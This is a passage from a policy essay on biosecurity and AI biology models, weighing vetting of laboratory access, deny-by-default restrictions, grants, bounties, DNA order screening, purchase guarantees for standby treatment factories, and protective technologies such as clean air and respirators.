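Mistakes in vetting could do far more harm in biology than in cybersecurity. Suppose that giving a laboratory access to a powerful biology model produces $1 million in benefits, that one approved laboratory in 10,000 employs someone who means harm, and that access raises that person's chance of causing a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Access is then worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost less than $1 trillion. Almost any software attack would cost less than that, but a severe pandemic might cost more. This supports keeping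 the riskiest biological capabilities close to "deny by default", the strictest of the three approaches to access, even where a similar restriction on security tools would hold back too many defenders.

### Which subsidies carry over

The restricted access used for software defense also works for biological defense if developers check the project and the laboratory's safety controls in addition to the applicant's identity. Credits are also useful for designing treatments and analyzing data, but they need to come with money for experiments. Grants matter more than they do in software because they can pay for trials, factories and disease monitoring.

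Software-style bounties for discovering weaknesses mostly don't work for biological threats. Paying strangers to find new ways to cause disease would create dangerous knowledge, and the weaknesses they found couldn't be fixed quickly. Buying up such discoveries, as Geer proposed for software flaws, has the same problem and would give people a reason to make more of them. A bounty can still work for faults in an AI model's safeguards or in the software that screens DNA orders, since the company responsible can fix those quickly.

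DNA screening resembles the weakest-link case, because a customer can try another seller if one turns them away. A funder would do more by paying for screening at sellers that lack it than by improving systems that already screen well.

Purchase guarantees are more useful in biology than in software, because each additional person costs money to protect. But the pneumococcal model depends on regular sales, and a treatment for an engineered virus may never have any. Suppose such an attack has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a firm would earn $2 billion from its treatment if one occurred. The firm expects $40 million a year, so it won't spend $60 million a year to keep a factory ready. A government could close the gap with an annual fee of slightly more than $20 million. If the factory would prevent $10 billion in damage during an attack, its expected benefit is $200 million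 a year. The contract should require regular drills in which the firm makes and delivers a test batch, because otherwise the government might not learn until an emergency that the firm can't supply the treatment.

Some protection needs no vetting because it gives an attacker little or no help. OpenAI's biodefense plan includes two examples, clean-air technology and better respirators, which can work against many airborne diseases. Bostrom's original idea of favoring protective technologies over dangerous ones works well here, although it doesn't work for a model that finds software flaws. These products also reduce ordinary illness, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.
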